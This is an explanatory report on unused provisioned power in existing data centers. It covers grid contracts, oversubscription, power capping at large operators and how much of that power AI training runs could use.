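# Unused power inside existing data centers and how much AI training it could supply

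## What provisioned power means, from the chip to the grid contract

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Its developer agrees with a utility on the most power the site may draw, and engineers size transformers, switchboards and cables to deliver it. Most of the time, the site draws less than either the agreement or the equipment allows. Part of the difference has a simple cause, such as a second building that hasn't been built yet, and part comes from planning for the worst case at every level of the electrical system. How much artificial intelligence (AI) training could run on the power that data centers are already allowed to draw but don't use?

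Unused power under an existing grid agreement can save developers years of waiting. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual construction time of a data center at 18 to 36 months and the grid side of the work at five to ten years. Unused power also matters for proposals to detect large training runs by their electricity use, because a run that fits under an existing limit requires no new request to a utility.

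### What a training run draws

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. Thousands of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers a little after each batch. Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. Training compute only loosely determines electricity use, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt and no run reaches the full arithmetic speed of its chips. The share of that speed a run reaches is its compute utilization.

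All the chips in a training run work on one job day and night, and their workload doesn't follow customer demand, which falls overnight. For this reason, Li, Piga and colleagues (2026) expect the power draw of GPU racks to vary less over time than that of ordinary server racks. Their paper, *Hardware Lifecycle-Aware Power Planning in Commercial Hyperscale Datacenters*, describes a decade of practice at Meta. A large run lasts for weeks, and one failed GPU can stop the whole job until engineers restart it. The energy researcher Tyler Norris, in an August 2025 post on data center utilization, cites Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model, which used up to 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs over 54 days and had 466 interruptions, nearly 80% of them linked to hardware faults.

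The load is much less even over a few seconds. The chips periodically stop computing to exchange results, and because they stop together, the cluster's power draw dips and recovers. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs in which software fills those pauses with dummy calculations to protect the grid and the site's own equipment from the swings. Even without that software, a meter that records half-hourly averages would smooth out the dips.

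### From the grid connection to the chip

Contracted capacity is the most power, in megawatts (MW), that a site may draw under its agreement with the utility or grid operator. Irish and British documents call it maximum import capacity, and the customer proposes the figure. *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026), from EirGrid, which runs Ireland's transmission grid, lists it among the details a developer provides when requesting a first meeting. A British connection agreement from National Grid records the figure as requested by the customer and agreed to by the company, and fixes it for 12 months except for increases. The network company then designs the connection for that capacity, as ESB Networks' *What is Maximum Import Capacity?* explains for Irish customers.

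Contracted power reduces what grid operators can offer other applicants, even if nobody draws it. According to Song and colleagues, operators generally calculate what they can still offer by subtracting the capacity they have already allocated from what their lines and substations can carry without overheating.

The utility's meter at the site boundary records the customer's power draw over short intervals, such as each half hour. This record is called interval meter data. Behind the meter, transformers lower the voltage in stages. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the load of training clusters, gives 13.8 kilovolts at the utility interface and 0.8 to 1.2 volts at the processor.

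Engineers install more transformer capacity than a data center is meant to draw. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) describes a vendor-neutral design from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In this design, a block with 100 MW of computers has three transformer sets of 50 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit close to the megawatt for most customers) plus a fourth as a spare. The transformers total 200 MVA, so adding up installed equipment can badly overestimate the most power the owner planned to draw. Downstream of these transformers, the design splits the computers into modules of, for instance, 2.5 MW, each with its own transformer, switchboard, generator and uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics that powers the computers until the generator starts.

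In the Meta cluster, power reaches the computers through main switchboards, each rated at about 3 MW. Planners allotted 2.7 MW of that to computing equipment and 300 kilowatts (kW) to cooling. Earlier Meta sites had assumed 2.5 MW for computing, so changing the planning assumption added 8% to the computing power allotted per switchboard. Provisioned power is the power that electrical equipment can deliver by design or that a planner has allotted to a given load, so it depends on both the equipment and planners' decisions.

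The main switchboard feeds intermediate switchboards, of roughly 1.25 MW each in the hierarchy that Li and colleagues describe, and these feed panels of 190 to 200 kW that supply the racks. Circuit breakers enforce the limits, with a delay that depends on the size of the overload. In an example from Ardestani and colleagues, a panel can run 10% over its rating for 17 minutes but trips within 60 seconds at 40% over, while a main switchboard may trip within 60 seconds at only 15% over. The delay leaves time for power capping, in which software slows processors to keep a circuit below its limit. Without capping, designers leave enough margin that a breaker never trips. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) points out that this margin wastes space, cooling and network connections as well as power.

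### Ratings and budgets for racks and chips

A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is the maximum sustained wattage for which the manufacturer rates the chip and its cooling. For the GB200 in Meta's cluster, it is 1,200 watts. The operator can set a lower limit. Meta planned for 960 watts because it projected that cutting each GPU from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by 5% and its power use by almost 17%, freeing power for additional GPUs. Norris adds that chips rarely run near their rated power anyway, and that keeping a whole rack or cluster at that level is extremely difficult.

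Planners treat racks in a similar way. The design power of a rack or server is its peak draw under its most demanding workload. The rack power budget is what planners expect the rack to draw at peak, and they usually set it lower, since the components seldom all peak together. Ardestani and colleagues work through the sum for a rack of 36 GB200 GPUs:

- With every component at its maximum, the rack would draw 72.1 kW.
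- Planners discount some components for typical use (solid-state drives to 60%, for example), which brings the figure to 56.0 kW.
- They take off roughly another tenth because simultaneous peaks are unlikely, and arrive at 49.2 kW.

Meta has already given the 23 kW between the top and bottom of that list to other racks, so it is not spare power. This practice is called oversubscription. It means installing equipment whose combined maximum draw exceeds the supply, because the equipment rarely all reaches its maximum at once. Li and colleagues credit it with about 20% more racks across Meta's fleet. The only power left over is the headroom beneath the budget. Headroom is the difference between a limit and the draw beneath it, so a headroom figure is useful only if it comes with a stated limit.

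Regulators have run into the same difficulty. Draft French tax rules would ask data centers to reach 55% "IT power utilization", the average power of the computing equipment divided by its potential maximum. *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency* (Rahkonen, 2026), written for the data center research and certification firm Uptime Institute, lists three possible values for that maximum: the total on the equipment's nameplates, the figure from the manufacturer's power calculator, and the capacity that the data center has allotted. Rahkonen expects few if any data centers to reach 55% if the maximum is nameplate power, but a site might reach it if the manufacturer's figure is used.

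### Cooling and conversion losses

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove it draw on the same grid connection. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. Challa and colleagues use values from 1.10 to 1.30. At a PUE of 1.20, a 100 MW grid contract leaves about 83 MW for computers.

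The overhead also varies with the weather, so power that is spare in winter may be needed for cooling in summer. Cooling demand on one of Meta's main switchboards rose during the summer of 2025, and Ardestani and colleagues warn that it can briefly exceed what planners allowed for.

Some of the computers' share of the power never reaches the chips either. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in the site's distribution wiring and transformers, 4–6% in the rack's power supply and 8–12% in the voltage regulators beside the chip. Compounded, these losses come to about 13–20%.

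### Load factor and capacity utilization

Norris quotes Duke Energy, a large American utility, telling North Carolina regulators in 2024 that data centers keep a consistent load factor around the clock, all year. That can be true of a site that uses little more than half of the power it has reserved, so a steady load doesn't mean that a data center is running at full capacity, as people often say.

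Load factor is a site's average draw divided by its own peak draw over a period. Capacity utilization is its draw divided by its contracted or provisioned capacity. Take a site with a contract for 100 MW that peaks at 60 MW and averages 54 MW:

Load factor = 54 / 60 = 90%

Capacity utilization = 54 / 100 = 54%

Multiplying the load factor by the ratio of peak to capacity gives average use as a share of capacity. Here that is 90% of 60%, or 54%. In Norris's own example, a site with the same 90% load factor peaks at 80% of its rating, so its average use is 72%. The load factor measures how flat demand is, not how much of the contract is in use.

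A site's peak draw matters more than its average for a training run, because the contract limits the most the site may draw at any time. Utilities check the highest readings. Electric Ireland's *What is the Maximum Import Capacity (MIC)*, for example, defines a customer's maximum demand as the highest level in 15-minute measurements. A new load that runs constantly can therefore use the 40 MW above the example site's peak, not the full 46 MW above its average. The availability of the other 6 MW varies with the rest of the site's work, so a training job could use it only by slowing down whenever that work picked up.

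Forty megawatts can power a lot of computing. Ardestani and colleagues budget 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100 GPUs. At that rate, the 16,000 GPUs used to train Llama 3 would need about 18 MW, before cooling and most of the network. But a 40 MW cluster is modest by 2026 standards, and the one Ardestani and colleagues describe has 150 MW.

### Four gaps that people add together

Not all 40 MW is readily available. The gap between contracted power and actual draw has several causes, which differ in what an operator would have to do before new work could start.

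Some provisioned power is **contracted but not yet built out or filled**, because developers sign for the finished campus and fill it over years. Norris notes that they may also request more than they expect to need soon, to avoid going through the connection process twice. A December 2025 Uptime Institute report, as summarized in Computing's *Datacentres accused of hoarding power capacity as AI demand surges*, found that most sites draw steadily and step up only when new facilities or equipment come online, and that some of the growth behind the extra requests never happens. In Ireland, EirGrid counts about 2,100 MVA under contract to data centers and other new technology loads on the transmission grid. In a passage quoted by the news site Gript, it expects demand to rise as those customers "build out towards their contracted load". This power can't be used immediately. An empty hall that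 has its switchboards and cooling still needs servers and network equipment, and where there is no hall, one has to be built first.

**Equipment that draws less than its rating** is the only source of unused power that can let some new work begin the same day, and only when the cause is idle chips. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates reported by Uptime Institute, GPU servers do useful work 75% to 85% of the time and otherwise idle at around 20% of nameplate power. If the chips are already busy and the planners set aside too much power, the operator can either buy more racks, provided there is floor space, cooling and network capacity for them, or let the existing chips run faster. After measuring its cluster, Meta raised the power limit from 960 to 1,020 watts per GPU, which improved performance by 2% to 3%.

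**Reserve power** is electrical capacity that operators leave idle so that the load survives the failure of a supply path. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes two common arrangements, "N+1", with one backup for each set of critical components, and "2N", with every power path duplicated. The equipment is live and could carry load immediately, but using it this way gives up the protection it exists to provide. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) cites a method that makes room for up to 33% more servers by using backup power in normal operation and reclaiming it after a failure. The operator would still have to obtain those servers. Reserve power can relieve a shortage inside the building, but it does not raise the capacity contracted with the utility, so the extra draw still has to fit within that limit.

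**Stranded power** is headroom that an operator cannot use because it sits behind the wrong switchboard or lacks space, cooling or network links. Baxi, Cummings and colleagues (2025), who built placement software for Microsoft, illustrate it in *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* with a simplified room that has 80 watts free but cannot take an 80-watt rack, because each of its two rows has only 40 watts to spare. In another version, the rack would fit in normal operation, but if one power supply failed, its partner would have to carry 200 watts, above its emergency limit of 180. Better placement helps mainly with new racks, because Microsoft treats installed ones as immovable. Meta found the same problem at full scale. Its main switchboards had about 160 kW of unallotted capacity on average, and 13% of them had less than 50 kW. Ardestani and colleagues put the stranded share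 at 5% to 10%. Moving support servers off the tightest switchboards would free some of this power, but moving GPU racks would mean re-laying large amounts of fiber.

Suppose, for illustration, that 25 of the example site's 100 MW are reserved for a building that does not exist yet. The equipment already in place can then supply 75 MW, which is 15 MW more than the peak draw of 60 MW. If 5 of those 15 MW are stranded, 10 MW remains for a steady new load, including its cooling. The operator would still need more chips to use any part of that 10 MW that idle machines cannot. Subtracting average draw from the contracted 100 MW, without these distinctions, would give 46 MW.

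## What operators measure in their own fleets

Google, Baidu and Meta have each published measurements of how much power their servers draw together. They compare that draw with the most the servers could draw, or with the power planners allotted to them, not with the capacity contracted with a utility. The results therefore describe unused power below limits inside the building, and operators have already installed racks to use some of it.

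### Google's early measurements

Fan, Weber and Barroso, in *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer* (2007), tracked the power use of groups of up to 15,000 Google servers for about six months. Adding up the parts of a typical server gave a nameplate figure, the manufacturer's maximum draw, of 251 watts, but the server never drew more than 145 watts in their most demanding tests. So they used each machine's measured maximum instead, and compared the sum of those maximums with the most power the group drew at any one time.

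The table shows their results for racks of 40 machines and clusters of about 5,000. Each power draw is a percentage of the machines' combined measured maximum.

| Workload | Highest draw of a rack | Highest draw of the cluster | Average draw of the cluster | Extra machines that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 98% | 93.5% | 68.0% | 7% |
| Gmail | 92% | 86.5% | 77.8% | 16% |
| Large batch jobs | nearly 100% | 90.1% | 69.6% | 11% |
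| Even mix of the three | not given | 85.4% | 72.1% | 17% |
| A real data center | not given | 71.9% | 59.5% | 39% |

The larger a group of machines, the less likely they are all to be busy at once. Some racks came so close to their maximum power that Fan and colleagues judged it unsafe to oversubscribe a single rack. They saw more room to oversubscribe a cluster or a whole facility. The real data center peaked lowest because it also included machines under repair, services still in development and services with little traffic.

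In the last row, a peak of 72% leaves 28% of the machines' combined maximum unused. That is enough room for 39% more machines, because 1 / 0.72 is 1.39. Planners who relied on nameplate ratings would have left room for 80% to 130% more. The data center's load factor was 83% (59.5 / 71.9), so its demand was fairly steady.

Fan and colleagues estimated most of these power draws from how busy the processors were, in ten-minute averages. Their estimates were within 1% of readings from the distribution equipment once they had allowed for a constant load, mostly network switches. This method would be less reliable today, and Meta reads power sensors instead. Li and colleagues, whose study of Meta's fleet is the most detailed of those published, found that one older generation of servers reaches peak power at about 70% processor use and a newer one at about 40%.

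*Increasing Large-Scale Data Center Capacity by Statistical Power Control* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reported a gap similar to the one in Google's study at the Chinese internet company Baidu. Planners there had allotted each server its measured maximum power until the budget was full, but over one week a data center drew an average of 70% of that budget. Baidu had enough work for the servers, since jobs often waited in a queue and the company was still building new data centers. The servers stayed below their maximum because workloads varied and because services that must answer users quickly need some spare capacity. The planning rule still kept Baidu from adding more machines. Wang and colleagues tested a looser rule on more than 400 servers, using software to keep total power within its limit, and found that 17% more servers produced 15% more throughput.

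### Statistical multiplexing

Engineers call the sharing of a supply among machines that rarely peak together statistical multiplexing. Govindan, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Profiling-based Techniques for Effective Power Provisioning in Data Centers*, tried it on a small scale, with up to ten servers behind one power distribution unit and a limit of 1,200 watts. The number of servers they could connect depended on how they estimated the draw:

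- At the 450 watts on the power supply's label, two servers fit.
- At the 385 watts from the manufacturer's calculator, three fit.
- When they measured a server running an online-shop benchmark and predicted the joint draw of several, six fit.
- A seventh fit if they accepted that the group would occasionally reach the limit and slowed the processors when it did.

With seven servers, response times in the slowest 5% of customer sessions were at least 1.78 seconds, up from 1.59. Adding an eighth server made the average response more than five times slower. With nine, no workable processor setting could keep the group within its limit.

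The gain also depended on the workload. A second benchmark averaged 217 watts per server and peaked at 219. Using measured power instead of the manufacturer's calculator still made room for more servers, but accepting occasional peaks above the limit made room for no further servers because the power draw hardly varied.

Govindan and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on only a handful of servers, so their experiment shows how the mechanism works but not how large the gain would be across a fleet.

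In *SmoothOperator* (2018), Hsu, Deng and colleagues studied three data centers at Facebook (now Meta), which had the variety of workloads that multiplexing requires. Web servers drew the most power when users were awake. Database servers peaked at night, when they compressed data for backups, and servers running batch jobs drew a lot of power at all hours.

Facebook had tended to group servers by service, which wasted this variety. A panel that fed only web servers reached its limit every day while the main switchboard above it still had plenty of headroom. New servers couldn't use that headroom because they can connect only at the lowest level. When Hsu and colleagues spread each service across many panels, the panels' peaks fell and up to 13% more machines fit on the same equipment.

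### Meta's fleet in 2026

Li and colleagues use power measurements from millions of Meta servers running thousands of services, on eight generations of processors and two of GPUs. They find that services typically draw 40% to 70% of their servers' design power, with a full range of about 20% to 90%.

Different services strain different parts of a server. A caching service mainly loads the memory and a video-conversion service mainly loads the processor, so neither pushes every component to its limit. Copies of the same service also use different amounts of power, because some regions are busier than others and the hardware varies. A few major services that Li and colleagues examined more closely averaged 85.6% of design power, so the typical range does not cover the services that use the most power.

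Meta collected these figures itself and published them as percentages. Li and colleagues don't give the underlying megawatts or the power draw of any named site, so an outsider cannot compare the figures with a utility's records. The 40% to 70% range describes services at one point in time, not the average for a building.

### How Meta sets a rack's power budget

If Meta sets a rack's power budget too low, it puts too many racks on one switchboard, and power capping slows them down. A budget that is too high leaves power unused and may lead Meta to build a data center it doesn't need. Li and colleagues note that overestimating by even a few percentage points can reduce the number of racks the fleet can hold by thousands.

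The planners set the power budget for each type of rack three times. They begin work on the first, the forecast budget, two to three years before mass production, when they can't yet measure the hardware. They take the maximum ratings in the rack's electrical specification and reduce them by factors based on experience with earlier racks.

The initial budget follows about three months before mass production. The teams that own the services run load tests to find the highest load a server can sustain before its performance suffers, and planners convert that load into watts. They then weight the result by the share of the rack's servers that each service will occupy:

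Initial budget = Σ(f × p) × n + s

Here f is a service's share of the servers, p is the power of one server at that service's highest sustainable load, n is the number of servers and s is the power of the rack's network switches. Take an invented rack of 30 servers, with 60% running a web service at 400 watts each, 40% running a database at 300 watts each, and switches that draw 300 watts:

(0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 300) × 30 + 300 = 11,100 watts

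This sum treats the web service and the database as if they peaked at the same moment. About a year into mass production, Meta has enough data to correct for that, and planners calculate what Li and colleagues call a correlation score:

Correlation score = sum of the separate peaks / highest joint draw

Suppose one workload peaks at 60 kW in the afternoon and another at 50 kW at night, and together they never draw more than 88 kW. The separate peaks add to 110 kW, so the score is 110 / 88 = 1.25. If both peaked at the same time, the joint peak would be 110 kW and the score would be 1. A higher score means that the peaks coincide less, despite the score's name.

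The refined budget divides the servers' part of the initial budget by this score:

Refined budget = Σ(f × p) / score × n + s

At a score of 1.25, the hypothetical rack's power budget falls from 11,100 to 8,940 watts, so a 190 kW panel has room for 21 such racks instead of 17.

The refined budget is safe only while workloads peak at different times. In case that pattern changes, Meta sets each service's power with deliberately cautious load tests, uses scheduling software to keep the planned mix of services on each rack type, and revises the budget as workloads shift.

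### From 13% and 11% to about 20%

Li and colleagues report that forecast budgets let Meta fit 13% more racks than planning by design power, and refined budgets add another 11%. For a rack type with both gains, the same power would support about 25% more racks (1.13 × 1.11 ≈ 1.25).

The figure for the whole fleet is lower, at approximately 20%. Li and colleagues describe it as a weighted average based on oversubscription and the racks' power footprints, which presumably means that each rack type's gain is weighted by the power those racks use. For example, with invented weights of 60% for racks that gained 25% and 40% for racks that gained 12%, the average would be just under 20%. Li and colleagues do not publish the real weights, so nobody outside Meta can reproduce the 20% or tell how much of it comes from AI racks.

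### Why a lightly loaded server may leave no power free

Less of Meta's power is available than the rough half implied by the 40% to 70% range, because the extra racks use some of it. The reading on each server is the same with or without those racks. Suppose a group of panels can deliver 100 kW and each server draws 60% of its design power. If Meta had filled the panels according to design power, the servers would draw 60 kW and leave 40 kW unused. With 20% more racks, the design power on the same panels adds up to 120 kW, so the servers draw 72 kW and leave 28 kW. At 70% of design power, they would draw 84 kW and leave 16 kW.

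The effect was stronger in Govindan and colleagues' experiment, where a server running the online-shop benchmark averaged 164 watts, 37% of the 450 watts on its label. Seven such servers together averaged about 1,150 watts, about 95% of what the distribution unit could supply.

Even the 16 or 28 kW in the Meta example may not always be available. Meta's power budgets must cover peak traffic during the worst failure it plans for across the fleet, so on an ordinary day the racks should draw less than their budgets even at the busiest hour. An operator who used that difference for a training run would need to slow or stop the run during such a failure.

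New hardware probably has more genuine slack. Meta deliberately starts with a high power budget, because raising it later can mean moving racks, and refines it only after a year of mass production. That slack may shrink too. Li and colleagues' PowerSight model predicts a server's power from its specifications and performance data, before sensor readings are available. In a test on one server generation, its prediction came within 2.5% of the rack budget.

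Other operators besides Meta also oversubscribe their power. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* calls oversubscription the main way the industry improves its use of power. *nvPAX* (2026), a paper on dividing power among servers, describes it at every level of the electrical system. Even the shares allotted to a site's halls can add up to more than the utility feed can deliver. The site can then have no spare power even when every hall is below its own limit.

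It is less clear how common this is outside the largest companies. Google, Baidu and Meta plan both the servers and the power supply, so they can match one to the other. Fan and colleagues point out that in a building with tenants, the landlord typically doesn't know what the tenants' machines are doing, and the tenants don't know the details of the electrical system. Both leave wide safety margins, partly because a tenant who overloads shared equipment may be liable for a neighbor's outage. Leased data centers may therefore have more unclaimed power than Meta's fleet, but none of these studies measured one.

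To find out whether power is unused and available, an auditor would need a reading from the panel, switchboard or utility meter, the power limit at that point, and the amount the operator has reserved for other equipment. Readings from individual servers can't provide any of this.

### What changes with AI racks

Meta's method depends on workloads peaking at different times, which training jobs do less. Li and colleagues therefore expect lower correlation scores for racks full of GPUs. If two training racks each peaked at 50 kW and together peaked at 98 kW, the score would be 1.02 and multiplexing would free only 2 kW. *Lit Silicon* (2025), a study of heat and performance in groups of GPUs, also describes plenty of room for oversubscription in inference (running finished models for users) but less in training, which uses nearly all of its provisioned power.

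The fleet data on AI also comes from older hardware. The GPUs in Li and colleagues' study are from NVIDIA's Ampere and Hopper generations, which came before the GB200s in Meta's 83,000-GPU cluster.

In a building full of ordinary servers, a training run that never pauses can use only the power left over when the building's draw peaks. In Google's data center, that was 28% of the machines' combined maximum draw, and Google could also have used it to run more ordinary servers.

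## Systems that let operators install more servers on the same power

An operator who installs more servers than a circuit can carry at full load needs a way to prevent an overload when they are all busy at once. The usual method is power capping, in which software monitors the circuit and slows some of the servers before the breaker trips. Facebook, Google and Microsoft described such systems between 2016 and 2021 and reported or estimated how many more servers the systems made room for. Their papers predate today's large AI clusters, but they show what it takes to run more servers on unused power.

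### How power capping works

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamo*, describe the system that Facebook had rolled out across all its data centers over the previous three years. Its basic unit is a controller, a program responsible for one panel and the several hundred servers that the panel feeds. It works in a loop:

1. Every three seconds, the controller collects a reading from the power sensor in each server and adds the readings up.
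2. It compares the total with the breaker's limit and acts if the total has passed a threshold, typically 99% of that limit.
3. It calculates the cut that would bring the total down to a target, by default 5% below the limit. It takes the cut from the least important services first and, within those, from the servers drawing the most power.
4. Each chosen server slows its processor to stay within a new, lower limit. This takes about two seconds.
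5. When the total falls below a third, still lower threshold, the controller lifts the limits. The distance between the thresholds stops the servers from speeding up and slowing down over and over.

Readings from the breakers' own meters weren't enough, because Facebook's breakers reported only at intervals of minutes and a single total wouldn't show which servers to slow.

Breakers tolerate a small overload for a while, but demand can rise quickly. Wu and colleagues saw a rack's power draw jump by as much as 30% within a minute, and a main switchboard's by 3%, so they aimed to complete every intervention in about 10 seconds.

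Other controllers protect the switchboards higher up the electrical system. Suppose a switchboard can supply 300 kW to two panels, each with a 200 kW breaker and a planned peak of 150 kW. If one panel draws 190 kW and the other 130 kW, both are within their breaker limits, but the switchboard is 20 kW over its limit. Dynamo cuts all 20 kW from the first panel because only that panel has exceeded its planned peak.

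### What Facebook gained

Wu and colleagues report that Facebook used Dynamo to fit 8% more servers into one of its data centers without changing the power supply. They don't give a figure for Facebook's other data centers. They also credit Dynamo with preventing 18 potential outages in six months. In one incident, a data center in Iowa was recovering from a failure when returning traffic and restarting servers drove the power draw on a switchboard to 1.3 times its normal daily peak. Dynamo slowed three rows of servers, which kept the switchboard below its limit until the surge passed.

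Facebook also used spare power without buying any servers. In Oregon, it ran the processors in a cluster of several thousand machines above their normal speed to process large batches of data. This made the work about 13% faster but raised power use by about 20%, which the planners had not allowed for, so Facebook used Dynamo as a safeguard. Over one day, a switchboard feeding the cluster ran close to its 1,250 kW limit, and Dynamo slightly slowed 600 to 900 servers on seven occasions, each lasting between 10 minutes and two hours.

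The more an operator cuts a server's power, the worse the server performs. When Wu and colleagues capped the power of a few web servers, response times increased gradually until the cut reached about 20% of the servers' power, and faster after that.

### Google's shared power supply

Google went further by changing the electrical system as well as the software. In *Data Center Power Oversubscription with a Medium Voltage Power Plane*, Sakalkar, Kontorinis and colleagues (2020) explain that Google's older data centers divided the load into blocks of 2 to 3 MW, each with its own backup generator. The generator limited each block, and Google could exceed the generator's capacity by less than 10%.

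The newer design connects tens of megawatts of equipment to one network at about 15 kilovolts, backed by a shared pool of generators. Google's 2007 measurements had shown that the machines in a larger group are less likely to peak at the same time, so more equipment fits under the same power limit. The design also strands less power, because a rack of AI chips can use what a distant row of storage machines leaves unused.

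Google's capping software is also less selective than Facebook's. Urgent and non-urgent jobs run on the same machines. When total power draw passes 98% of the limit, the software suspends every non-urgent job on the network at once, usually within two seconds and at most within four. In a test at a partly filled site, this cut power draw by 15% in about two seconds. Urgent jobs continue at full speed, but roughly a third of the suspended jobs fail when they resume and have to start again.

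This changes the sum that decides how much equipment fits. Sakalkar and colleagues use the same calculation as Google's 2007 study:

Extra equipment = 1 / highest draw − 1

The equipment's highest total power draw is a fraction of its combined maximum. If Google couldn't stop any work, it would have to base the number of servers it installs on that highest draw. Because it can stop non-urgent jobs, only the urgent ones have to fit within the available power.

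| Work that must fit under the limit | Highest draw | Extra equipment |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs, in the cluster with the highest total draw | 85% | about 17% |
| Urgent jobs only, in the cluster where they drew the most | about 80% | 25% |
| Urgent jobs only, in the cluster where they drew the least | 50.7% | 97% |

Google started at 25% because its records from January 2018 to June 2019 indicated that this would be safe with the job mix of any cluster it had measured. Sakalkar and colleagues report that the design has allowed 25% or more over several years at multiple campuses. However, the two shared networks they describe in detail were still being filled. The equipment on them could draw a combined maximum of 20 MW at one and 22 MW at the other. Those measurements are therefore better evidence for the planning rule than for how a full site behaves.

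In this design, the utility feeds can carry about a third more power than the generators, so on an ordinary day the site can draw more from the grid than it could keep running in a blackout. Google expects to suspend jobs only when both feeds fail, which in typical locations means a few hours a year at most. A training run could use the extra power if its owner accepted that it would stop if both feeds failed. Sakalkar and colleagues give the capacity of the equipment but not the terms of any grid agreement, so it is unclear how much of the extra power Google has contracted for.

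### Microsoft's guesses about its customers' work

Facebook and Google know what most of their servers are doing. A public cloud company such as Microsoft rents out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server, and can't see what customers run on them. If it slows a whole server, it may slow one customer's online shop along with another's overnight calculation.

*Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* describes how Microsoft infers the kind of work a virtual machine does from how busy its processor is over time. People use websites more by day than by night, so a virtual machine with a regular 24-hour pattern is probably serving people, and Microsoft treats it as urgent. Many automated jobs that run every hour or every few hours also repeat every 24 hours, so the software separates them by checking whether a 24-hour pattern fits the record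 much better than an eight-hour one. A machine-learning model trained on these labels uses the customer's past behavior to classify each new virtual machine before it starts. The model correctly identified 99% of the urgent ones.

When an enclosure of 12 servers nears its power limit, the controller halves the speed of the processor cores that run non-urgent work, then raises it in small steps as far as the limit allows. In an experiment on one server limited to 230 watts, slowing all cores equally made the urgent application's slowest responses 18% slower. Slowing only the cores that ran non-urgent work left those responses almost unchanged, but the non-urgent work took 28% longer.

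Microsoft estimated that the older method of slowing whole servers would let it set aside 6.2% less power for each enclosure. With predictions, the figure rose to 12.1%, enough to fit nearly 14% more enclosures. The gain depended on how much work Microsoft was willing to slow:

- With no slowing of urgent work at all, the reduction was 11.0%.
- If Microsoft also treated all outside customers' work as urgent, it was 8.4%.

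Microsoft calculated these figures, rather than counting installed servers, by applying its rules to three months of power records from 1,440 enclosures in 2018 and to statistics on virtual machines from April 2019. By the time of the paper's 2021 conference version, Microsoft had put the controller and the prediction models on thousands of servers but had tested the software that spreads urgent and non-urgent work across servers only in simulation.

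### Using the reserve

All these systems fill power that servers leave unused. A different Microsoft system fills the power that operators hold back in case a supply fails. Zhang, Kumbhare and colleagues (2021), in *Flex*, start from a room with four supplies, of which any three must be able to carry the whole load. In a 9.6 MW room, each supply is rated at 2.4 MW:

Load that three supplies can carry = 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 MW

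Reserve = 9.6 − 7.2 = 2.4 MW, or 25% of the total

Extra load if the reserve is used = 2.4 / 7.2 = 33%

The reserve is spread across all four supplies, which run all the time at no more than three-quarters of their rating, so an operator can add load to them. If the room is drawing the full 9.6 MW and one supply fails, its 2.4 MW moves instantly to the other three. Each then carries 3.2 MW, or 133% of its rating. When their batteries are near the end of their life, Microsoft's supplies can withstand that overload for 10 seconds, after which the remaining supplies could fail in turn.

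Flex has to shed up to a quarter of the room's load in those 10 seconds, and it divides the work into three classes:

- **Work with copies elsewhere**, such as web search and data analysis, can be shut down completely. Other sites with separate power take over.
- **Work that can run slower**, including many virtual machines, drops to a preset level, typically 75% to 85% of its allotted power.
- **Everything else** keeps running untouched.

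Unless a service's owners choose otherwise, Flex slows the racks that can run slower before it shuts any down. In a test that used 360 servers to represent the racks of a room at 80% load, it shut down 64% of the racks whose work had copies elsewhere and slowed 51% of those that could run slower. The whole response took about two seconds, and the slowed machines' longest response times rose by 4.7% overall. In Microsoft's live data centers, detection and response together took about 3.5 seconds.

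Such emergencies should be very rare. Unplanned supply outages total about an hour a year, and Microsoft can schedule the roughly 40 hours of annual maintenance for nights and weekends. Even when a supply fails, the room may not be busy enough to need any cuts. Zhang and colleagues examined 128 fully allotted rooms without Flex and found that they peaked at 65% to 80% of the power outside the reserve. If those rooms had the four-supply layout, their peaks were about 49% to 60% of what the supplies could deliver together. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a room using its whole reserve would need no intervention 99.99% of the time.

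The mix of work limits the gain much more than timing does. In Microsoft's typical mix, 13% of the allotted power goes to work with copies elsewhere, 56% to work that can run slower and 31% to the rest. Shutting down all the work with copies and slowing all the work that can run slower by 15% to 25% would free roughly 21% to 27% of a full room's load, and the worst case requires 25%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the work with copies from their simulations, 15% of the room's capacity had to stay unused. The gain in servers would then fall from a third to about 13%.

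Microsoft's first installations came close to that lower figure. They used 42% of the reserve, which made room for about 14% more load, and relied only on slowing servers. The older buildings couldn't support more because their transformers, cables and generators could not carry the full load continuously and their batteries could not sustain the largest overload for long enough. The 33% is therefore a theoretical ceiling for existing buildings, but Microsoft planned to fix both problems in new data centers at an extra cost of about 3%.

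Many buildings can't use the method even to that extent. Some have a separate backup unit that is used only after a failure, so it can't power servers in normal operation. In others, every supply has a full duplicate, and if one of the pair fails, the other might have to carry twice its normal load.

### Whether training could use the same power

Each of these systems has to reduce part of the load when power runs short. Training seems a good candidate because no user is waiting for an answer while a model trains.

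AI jobs are harder to pause than ordinary ones. Google found that AI chips could keep computing, and drawing power, for several seconds after software suspended the job that fed them. It therefore ends these jobs instead of suspending them, which would force a training run to restart from its last saved state. Slowing the chips avoids the restart. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues wrote that some hardware, including GPUs, might not support this, but Meta now sets power limits on the GPUs in its 83,000-GPU cluster.

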